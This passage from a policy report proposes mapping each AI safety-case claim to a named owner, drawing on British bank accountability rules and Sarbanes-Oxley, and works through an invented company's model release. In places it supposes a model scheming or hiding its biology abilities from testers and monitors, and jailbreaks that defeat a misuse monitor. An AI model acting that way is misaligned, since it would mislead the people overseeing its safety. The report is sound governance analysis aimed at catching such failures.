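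- **Duty of responsibility.** If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can punish the senior manager in charge of that area for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

The regulator has to prove that the manager did not act reasonably. Parliament had voted to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that rule before it took effect.

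The map may be the most useful part for an AI company, because it can reveal gaps in responsibility before anything goes wrong. If OpenAI had tried to write down who was responsible for monitoring research runs in May 2026, it might have noticed that nobody was. A regulator with such a map could also have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, or at least established who had taken on the team's duties.

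### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. The data moved successfully, but the new system failed at once. Customers couldn't use online banking or their branches properly, and TSB didn't return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million.

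SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the system and was to run it. SABIS relied on dozens of subcontractors. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was the senior manager responsible for TSB's side of the arrangement.

Before the move, SABIS assured TSB in writing that it was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, found that Abarca had not done enough to establish whether he could rely on this assurance. Some of the assurances described work that SABIS and its subcontractors expected to do but had not finished. Abarca also had not made sure that TSB properly reassessed SABIS's abilities during the project, even after problems forced the bank to postpone the move from 2017.

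In April 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier adequately. His mistake was to treat the supplier's statement that it was ready as evidence that it was. He hadn't built the system, and the PRA didn't accuse him of dishonesty. The fine would have been £116,600 if he hadn't agreed to settle.

An AI company's security chief could make the same mistake by accepting a cloud provider's letter stating that nobody can reach the weights, and a biology lead could make it by accepting a contractor's word that its test was as hard as laboratory work. Under the standard in the TSB case, both would have to ask what the supplier had checked, look at some of the evidence themselves, and ask again after a major change. They wouldn't have to guarantee the result, and a manager who had done all this and was still wrong would have a good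 defence.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the chain of certificates

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. The chief executive and the finance chief of every listed company must now sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They certify that:

- they have read the report, and to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission;
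- the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for the company's controls over what it discloses, and have evaluated them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the financial controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff who play a significant part in those controls.

An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate under the act's criminal provision can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to 20 if they sign it wilfully. If misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts, both executives may have to repay a year's bonuses, even if the misconduct was somebody else's.

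A chief executive can't personally check all the accounts of a company with 50 subsidiaries. Many companies therefore ask lower-level managers to sign certificates too, a practice called sub-certification. The head of a factory might certify its stock and the regional finance director its sales. Each certificate supports the one above it, up to those signed by the two executives. The law doesn't require these lower-level certificates, and they don't relieve the executives of responsibility.

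This chain closely resembles the tree of claims in a safety case. An AI company could have the biology lead, the monitoring lead and the security chief each certify their own branch before the chief executive certifies the whole. Somebody would still have to check how the branches fit together. The words "to my knowledge" mean that a signer who asks few questions can truthfully certify more.

The prosecution of Richard Scrushy showed how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew. Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars, and he was the first chief executive charged under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him.

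### Does personal accountability work?

The PRA published its own evaluation of the Senior Managers Regime in December 2020. It surveyed firms, interviewed senior managers and others in the industry, and consulted its supervisors. About 95% of the firms that responded said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the PRA was asking firms about its own rules, and few firms would want to tell their regulator that their managers behaved no better. The evaluation also couldn't compare these banks with similar banks outside the regime, because all the similar banks had joined on the same day. It is reasonable evidence that managers understood their duties better, but not that banks became safer.

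Research on a similar Australian regime reached a similar conclusion. In *Does Executive Accountability Enhance Risk Management and Risk Culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) found that executives had become more diligent about the risks in their areas. This finding also relies largely on what people in the industry said in interviews.

Researchers know more about Sarbanes-Oxley, but the results are mixed. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered executives of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices hardly reacted. Hirtle (2006) studied only the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose slightly when they certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to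 check, which could explain why investors valued a signature more. An AI company's safety claims are harder still to check, so signatures on them might carry more information, provided that signing a false claim has consequences for the signer.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers relied less on accounting judgements to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions were harder to call false than accounting judgements, which auditors might challenge.

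Personal accountability could have a similar effect on safety claims. A testing lead who becomes personally accountable for the statement "this model can't help a novice make a weapon" might run better tests, but might also change the statement to "this model scored below 60% on our biology test", which is safer to sign and much less useful. A reviewer therefore has to check that each claim is still strong enough to support the one above it.

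Sarbanes-Oxley also introduced a new regulator for auditors, stronger audit committees and outside audits of financial controls, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of a signature. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but found only weak evidence that the act was the cause.

Laboratory experiments are better at isolating the effect of accountability, though their conditions are less like those in a real company. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews them. People think more carefully and less one-sidedly if they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to well-informed listeners whose views they don't know. It also helps if the listeners will judge how they reached the decision, not just how it turned out.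 People who know what the listeners want tend to say it, and people who have already made up their minds tend to defend their decision.

An AI company should therefore appoint an owner for each claim before testing starts, and have the owner explain the claim to someone who hasn't announced a launch date. An owner who is asked to sign the night before release will probably defend a decision that has already been made.

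Regulators have punished very few people under the British regime. Besides Abarca, the best-known case is Jes Staley of Barclays, whom regulators fined in 2018 for trying to unmask the author of an anonymous letter. In June 2025, a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley and a fine of about £1.1 million because he had approved a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Prosecutions over false certificates are also rare in the United States. The low numbers could mean either that personal accountability deters misconduct or that regulators seldom use their powers.

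The British government has decided to keep the regime, but in July 2025 it proposed to halve the burden on firms, partly by having regulators approve fewer senior roles in advance and by taking the rules on certifying less senior staff out of legislation. The regulators proposed smaller changes that they could make themselves, such as allowing more time to find a permanent replacement when a manager leaves suddenly and requiring less frequent reporting of changes to statements of responsibilities. They planned to settle these in 2026, while the larger changes needed Parliament's approval. None of the proposals would abolish the statements, the maps or the duty to take reasonable steps.

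### Scapegoats, paperwork and empty posts

The TSB case gives some support to critics who say these regimes produce scapegoats. Many people contributed to the failure, including executives at TSB and SABIS, but Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined. However, companies and regulators can also single someone out without such a regime, as they did at HBOS. A statement of responsibilities at least sets out who answers for what before anyone knows what will fail, which makes it harder to choose a convenient culprit afterwards. In New York, the RAISE Act expressly leaves a developer free to argue that another person was responsible for a catastrophe, so an AI company may have a reason to look for someone else to blame.

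The danger is greatest when a company gives someone responsibility without power. If a monitoring lead is accountable for coverage but can't stop an unmonitored experiment, that accountability only determines whom to blame. The power to stop work, which military duty holders have, therefore protects the accountable person as well as the public.

Another objection is that people who fear punishment will spend their time on paperwork. The government seems to take this seriously, since it aims to halve the regime's burden. Managers who may have to prove years later that they acted reasonably have good reason to keep every email and ask for written assurances whenever they can. But the PRA fined Abarca even though he had written assurances, because he hadn't tested them. Regulators can discourage useless paperwork by giving no credit for it. An AI company could discourage it by limiting each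 owner to a few pages on what they checked, what they doubt and what would change their mind.

Good candidates may also refuse the posts. In *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors*, Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) found that the cost of insuring directors against lawsuits doubled after the act. Companies still filled their boards, and even enlarged them, but they had to pay directors more, and fewer of those directors were serving executives of other companies.

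Personal liability could deter experts from taking responsibility for safety claims, and the closest example for AI companies comes from computer security. In 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, claiming that they had misled investors about the company's defences before a major Russian hack. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Brown still spent two years as a defendant, which other security chiefs have probably noticed. Few people are qualified to judge whether a model can help make a biological weapon, so losing even two or three of them could leave a less qualified person responsible for a claim. Companies can reduce this risk by paying their experts' legal costs and promising not to punish honest mistakes. British rules allow firms to cover a manager's legal costs but not the fine.

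The objection that fits AI best is that some failures are beyond any one person's control. The Hugging Face breach involved a mistaken view of a model's abilities, a gap in monitoring, badly chosen test tasks and responders who didn't know what other teams had seen. Punishing one person for the whole breach would be unfair and would teach the others little. Britain's answer is to judge each manager only on whether they took reasonable steps in their own area. That works when regulators and managers broadly agree on what is reasonable. In 2018, a bank's technology chief could find plenty of guidance on supervising a supplier. There is no comparable agreement on how long to spend drawing out a model's hidden abilities, or on how many planted examples a monitor should catch.

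This is a strong argument against fining individuals for false AI safety claims today, except when they lied or ignored a plain warning, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to name the person responsible for each claim. Regulators could ask for a statement of responsibilities and a map now and, after an incident, inspect what each owner had done. Those records would also help regulators work out which steps are reasonable, which they would need to know before they could fairly punish anyone for not taking them.

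## What would a complete map of claims to roles look like for one model?

A complete map for one release can fit on two pages. It lists each claim with its owner, the people who supply and check the evidence, the approver, and the events after which nobody may rely on the claim. In the example below, the company Northmoor, its model Tern, and all figures about them are invented.

Northmoor has about 600 employees and wants to offer its model, Tern, to paying customers through its own servers for six months. Tern is very good at hacking, so Northmoor relies on a monitor to catch misuse. Tern's biology scores are low enough for Northmoor to argue that it can't help a novice make a weapon. Some of the claims go to a review group of three people who work outside research and report to the Board's safety committee.

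| Claim | Claim owner | Evidence producer | Reviewer | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: Tern can't give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon | Biology lead | Biology testers | Outside biosecurity laboratory | Chief executive |
| Full effort: the tests drew out everything Tern can do | Head of evaluation | Elicitation team | Review group | Chief executive |
| Detection: the monitor raises an alarm for at least 95% of misuse | Head of monitoring | Monitoring engineers | Outside red team | Chief executive |
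| Coverage: the monitor runs on every use of Tern, including research | Head of computing | Cluster engineers | Review group | Head of research |
| Response: staff stop serious misuse within 30 minutes of opening an alarm | Head of security operations | Duty officers, through drills | Review group | Chief executive |
| Signal: Tern's written reasoning is a fair guide to what it does | Head of training | Training engineers | Monitoring specialist | Head of research |
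| Alignment: Tern doesn't covertly work against Northmoor or its customers | Alignment lead | Alignment testers | Outside evaluators | Chief executive |
| Weights: neither criminal groups nor a single employee can copy the weights | Chief information security officer | Security engineers and the cloud provider | Outside security firm | Board's safety committee |
| Configuration: customers get the version that Northmoor tested | Head of product | Release engineers | Member of the evaluation team | Chief executive |
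| Fit: the other nine claims together make the release safe enough | Chief safety officer | Safety case team | Outside reviewers who read the whole case | Board's safety committee |

The approver in each row decides whether work that depends on the claim may go ahead. The head of research approves two claims because they must be true before staff start using Tern internally, months before the launch. The Board's committee approves the weights and fit claims because the chief executive has a conflict of interest in both. The chief executive and the committee must therefore both agree to the release. The chief executive also signs for the residual risk.

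### When each claim expires

| Claim | Expires when | A dispute goes first to |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | A test score passes the limit, or Northmoor lets customers fine-tune Tern | Chief safety officer |
| Full effort | A new method raises any score by more than five points | Chief safety officer |
| Detection | A new jailbreak works, or the monitor catches less than 95% of planted examples | Chief safety officer |
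| Coverage | Anyone runs Tern without the monitor | Head of research |
| Response | A drill takes longer than 30 minutes | Chief safety officer |
| Signal | Tern has any further training | Head of research |
| Alignment | Tern has any further training, or staff find it deceiving a user | Chief safety officer |
| Weights | Northmoor adds a data centre, discovers a break-in, or learns of a model with much better hacking skills | Board's safety committee |
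| Configuration | Tern gets a new tool or a longer memory | Chief executive |
| Fit | Any other claim expires | Board's safety committee |

All ten claims also expire after six months. If the person in the last column can't settle a dispute within two working days, it goes to the Board's safety committee.

A developer can easily forget to plan for a claim's expiry. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation needed to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that some of these abilities also make a model more useful, so the company would be working to create them. It recommends that the safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Northmoor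 has the same problem, because its researchers are trying to build models with the capabilities it now claims are missing.

An expiry event may cancel only some of the evidence. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register in which each item of evidence has an owner, a review date and a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, its tools or the monitor's settings. When a component changes, the evidence may be unaffected, or someone may have to confirm it, repeat the test or discard it. By default, a major model update invalidates evidence that depends critically on the model, while evidence that depends on it only peripherally needs a review. If an item has no listed dependencies, staff must repeat the test after any change larger than a patch, so nobody gains by leaving the list blank.

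Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme doesn't account for small changes that add up, and that nobody has tested it in practice. Northmoor would need its own limit, such as a full retest after every tenth patch.

### What other proposals assign

Northmoor could borrow parts of its map from published proposals, but most of them assign people to something broader than a claim. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends a register in which each risk has an individual owner, an action plan and indicators to watch. A chief risk officer challenges the owners but doesn't own any risks. One person at Northmoor would then own biological risk, even though it depends on the biology tests, the monitor and weight security, which three different teams control. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which any company may copy, also assigns responsibility for risks,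 using the EU Code's four kinds of duty.

Another proposal, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), covers only the decision whether a company may use a new model internally. A team of staff tests the model, sets up the controls and writes a report, and an independent board decides. This separates the approver from everyone else, but the team would report on controls it set up itself. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends putting development and testing under separate management, which would help.

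*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a matrix that looks more like Northmoor's map than any other proposal does. The matrix sets the people involved in an AI system against the stages of the system's life, and each cell is meant to hold a level of responsibility. The paper leaves the cells blank because the right entries depend on the system. Srivastava's register is closer to Northmoor's map in substance. It also requires the approver of a system that could do severe or irreversible harm to be someone other than its evaluators and business owners. But the register's owners answer for items of evidence, so Northmoor would still need people to answer for the claims it infers from that evidence.

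Companies have had little outside pressure to be this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft 75% on having clearly defined owners for every key risk, although Microsoft's framework assigned the decisions only to "Executive Officers (or their delegates)".

### Why someone has to own the whole

Suppose all ten owners at Northmoor do careful work, and each claim is 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For Northmoor to be 95% confident in all ten together, each would have to be about 99.5% likely.

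The 60% figure depends on the claims being independent. If all ten could fail only together, through one shared mistake, the chance that they all hold would be 95%. If no two could fail together, the ten 5% doubts would add up to 50%, leaving a 50% chance that they all hold.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains a smaller example, the claim that a company can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Confidence in this claim depends on seven probabilities, each of which must be about 99.3% for the company to be 95% confident. Such numbers are more useful for finding weak points than for measuring safety. The same paper cites interviews with 19 safety practitioners, only one of whom viewed numerical methods positively.

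A disaster can require more than one claim to be false, so a 60% chance that all ten claims are true doesn't mean a 40% chance of disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the biology claim is wrong, and the monitor misses 5% of attempts to misuse Tern's knowledge of biology. If the two failures are independent, there is a 0.5% chance that the claim is wrong and the monitor misses a given attempt.

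Now suppose the head of product has the biology part of the monitor turned off to save computing power, reasoning that a model that can't help make a weapon doesn't need it. If the biology claim is wrong, nothing will catch the misuse, so the figure rises from 0.5% to 10%. OpenAI had left a model unmonitored for a similar reason before the Hugging Face breach.

Each owner at Northmoor could defend this change. The biology claim is as likely to be true as before, the monitor still catches 95% of the misuse it looks for, and the head of computing can truthfully report that the monitor is running. Only the chief safety officer, who owns the fit claim, is responsible for noticing the twentyfold increase. Northmoor should therefore require the chief safety officer's agreement before anyone weakens one safeguard because of another claim.

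Even with the whole monitor running, the two failures might have a common cause. For example, Tern might hide its knowledge of biology from both the testers and the monitor. Srivastava recommends that companies not assume failures are independent unless they have shown it. Without that assumption, failure rates of 10% and 5% mean that both could fail in 0% to 5% of cases. At the top of that range, the monitor fails only when the biology claim is also wrong, which is when Northmoor needs the monitor.

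### A bad result two days before release

Northmoor plans to release Tern on a Thursday. On Tuesday morning, a biology tester tries new scaffolding, and Tern scores 68% on the main biology test. Its previous best was 47%, and Northmoor had set the limit at 60% before testing began.

The tester reports the result on a form that goes to the biology lead, the outside biosecurity laboratory and the chief safety officer at the same time, so no single manager can hold it back. The chief safety officer informs the chief executive and the Board's safety committee that day.

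The biology lead halts the release. Any claim owner at Northmoor can do this alone when their own claim is in doubt, and so can the chief safety officer. To lift the halt, the biology lead has to sign a claim again, the laboratory has to respond in writing, and the chief executive and the committee have to approve the release again. Lifting a halt takes more people because a mistaken release could help someone make a weapon, while a mistaken halt might cost Northmoor a few days of sales.

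Several other claims reopen along with the biology claim:

- Full effort has expired because the new scaffolding raised a score by 21 points. The elicitation team has to try it on the hacking and alignment tests too.
- Detection reopens because the engineers had tested the monitor mainly on hacking, and now it may have to catch biological misuse by a model that can really help.
- Fit has expired because two of the claims under it have.

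The weights claim is still true as worded, because the new score doesn't make the weights easier to steal. But Northmoor chose to protect them against criminals, not governments, when it believed Tern couldn't help make a weapon. The chief safety officer has to decide whether that level of security is still enough.

Northmoor records the score and the test settings, who learned of the result and when, who halted the release, and which claims were reopened. It also keeps the old and new wording of any claim that changes, along with each objection and the reply to it.

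By Wednesday evening, the testers may have found that the scaffolding let Tern look up the answers online. If the laboratory agrees and the other reopened claims also hold up, the release can go ahead on Thursday. If the score is genuine, Northmoor has to give up the biology claim and show that its safeguards can prevent biological misuse, which will take longer than a day. If nobody knows yet, Northmoor delays the release. Srivastava's rules also forbid a full release while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

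Under pressure, someone may suggest raising the limit to 70%, but the same rules require a company to fix its limit before the test. Someone else may suggest releasing Tern to only 5% of customers. Srivastava would reject this too, because fewer people could misuse the model but nothing would stop those who had access from doing so. Northmoor could release Tern with a separate filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, but only if it had already tested the filter.

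Anyone who approves the release at this point has to understand what changed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which they argue that they understand the system, the safety argument and the decision well enough, and list what they don't understand. Others can then test whether the decision-makers can explain the argument, challenge it, and predict what would follow from a change. At Northmoor, a reviewer could ask the chief executive why a biology score casts doubt on the hacking tests. Barrett and colleagues designed these tests of understanding but haven't yet found out whether they work in practice.

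### Resignations, gaps, suppliers and conflicts

Suppose the head of monitoring resigns a month after the release. A named deputy takes over the detection claim the same day, because someone has to handle reports of new jailbreaks. The permanent successor has ten working days to study the evidence, question the engineers, and either accept the claim in writing or refuse it. Until the successor decides, Northmoor can keep serving its existing customers but can't use the claim to justify a wider release. If the successor refuses, the claim expires. The departing head should leave a written list of doubts, and a member of the Board's committee should ask them whether the claim was a reason for leaving.

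Two owners may also disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. Northmoor's map leaves a gap at one of these boundaries. The detection claim covers events until the monitor raises an alarm, and the response claim covers them from when somebody opens it. If an alarm goes unread for two hours, both owners' claims are still true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* closes a similar gap in its seven-day example by adding a claim that each step follows the last without delay.

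Northmoor can't foresee every gap, so by default the chief safety officer should be responsible for anything that falls between two claims until they assign it to someone. In this case, the chief safety officer should probably count the 30 minutes from when the alarm sounds and make the head of security operations, who controls how many people are on duty, responsible for the whole period.

A claim can also depend on a supplier. Suppose Northmoor's monitor runs on another company's model. If the supplier updates that model, the monitor may start missing attacks it used to catch. The head of monitoring is still responsible for the detection claim and needs a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change. If the supplier refuses, the head of monitoring can test the monitor with planted examples every day or find another supplier.

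Northmoor's own customers have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues considered an invented robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that frontier developers don't currently make these available. Northmoor could give its customers the list of claims with their expiry events, and notify them whenever a claim expires.

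The last difficulty is that an approver may own a claim. If the head of training leaves and the head of research takes over the signal claim, the head of research would be approving internal use based on their own claim. The chief executive should then give the approval instead. If the chief executive owns a claim, the Board's committee should decide. This is hardest in a company of 20 people, where the founder may train the model, own half the claims and choose the release date. An outside director should approve such a company's releases, and the company should pay for outside reviewers before it hires more staff to write the safety case.

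### Is there time for all this?

Companies that release models a few weeks apart could reasonably object that they have no time to do this. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months and covered one argument about one model. They would have needed nearly three weeks working full time. A company couldn't repeat that for every claim in every release.

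It doesn't have to, because a claim and its safeguards can stay in use until an expiry event. Suppose Northmoor finishes Tern 2 five weeks after Tern. It has trained the new version further on computer code but kept the same monitor, staff and cloud provider:

- Response and weights carry over, provided that Tern 2 isn't a much better hacker than Tern.
- Coverage and configuration need a quick check that nothing has changed.
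- Biology, full effort, detection, signal and alignment need new tests because the model itself is different.
- Fit needs a new review and a new signature.

Reuse saves only some of the testing, since half the claims are about the model itself. But Northmoor doesn't have to rebuild its security, which can take years, and some of the new tests are quick. Engineers could run 59 staged attacks on the monitor overnight. If the attacks are independent and realistic and the monitor catches them all, then by Srivastava's formula Northmoor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of such attacks.

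Existing policies already allow reuse. Anthropic says in its industry recommendations that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so a developer wouldn't need a new one for each release. METR's example framework has the company fully reassess its most capable models at least every six months, but exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer".

These comparisons can hide a slow decline. Lee and colleagues describe a "marginal safety claim", which is the claim that a system is at least as safe as the version before it. Suppose Northmoor treats a drop of one percentage point in the monitor's catch rate as close enough. After ten releases, the rate could have fallen from 95% to 85% without any comparison failing. Northmoor should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed.

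Owners can also start earlier. An owner who has followed a model for two months needs much less time in the last week. Under METR's example framework, the company runs lighter tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, after each later stage of training, and before the model gets new tools. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends doing most of the risk work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

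Frequent releases still leave little time to correct mistakes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer needs one month to notice a rising risk and fix it, though it calls that figure arbitrary. If Northmoor needs a month too, it will barely have fixed a problem in Tern before Tern 2 is ready. Northmoor shouldn't release the new version while a claim that both versions depend on is open.

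Reuse also makes it tempting to copy an old claim forward without reading it. Barrett and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written documents could lead to a safety case that nobody properly understands. Each owner at Northmoor should therefore sign again for every release and list what has changed since the last signature, or state that nothing has.

None of this will help much when Northmoor builds a far more capable model. Nearly all the claims in its safety case will expire at once, and Northmoor may need months to replace them. If it keeps to a five-week schedule, it will release that model without a safety case.
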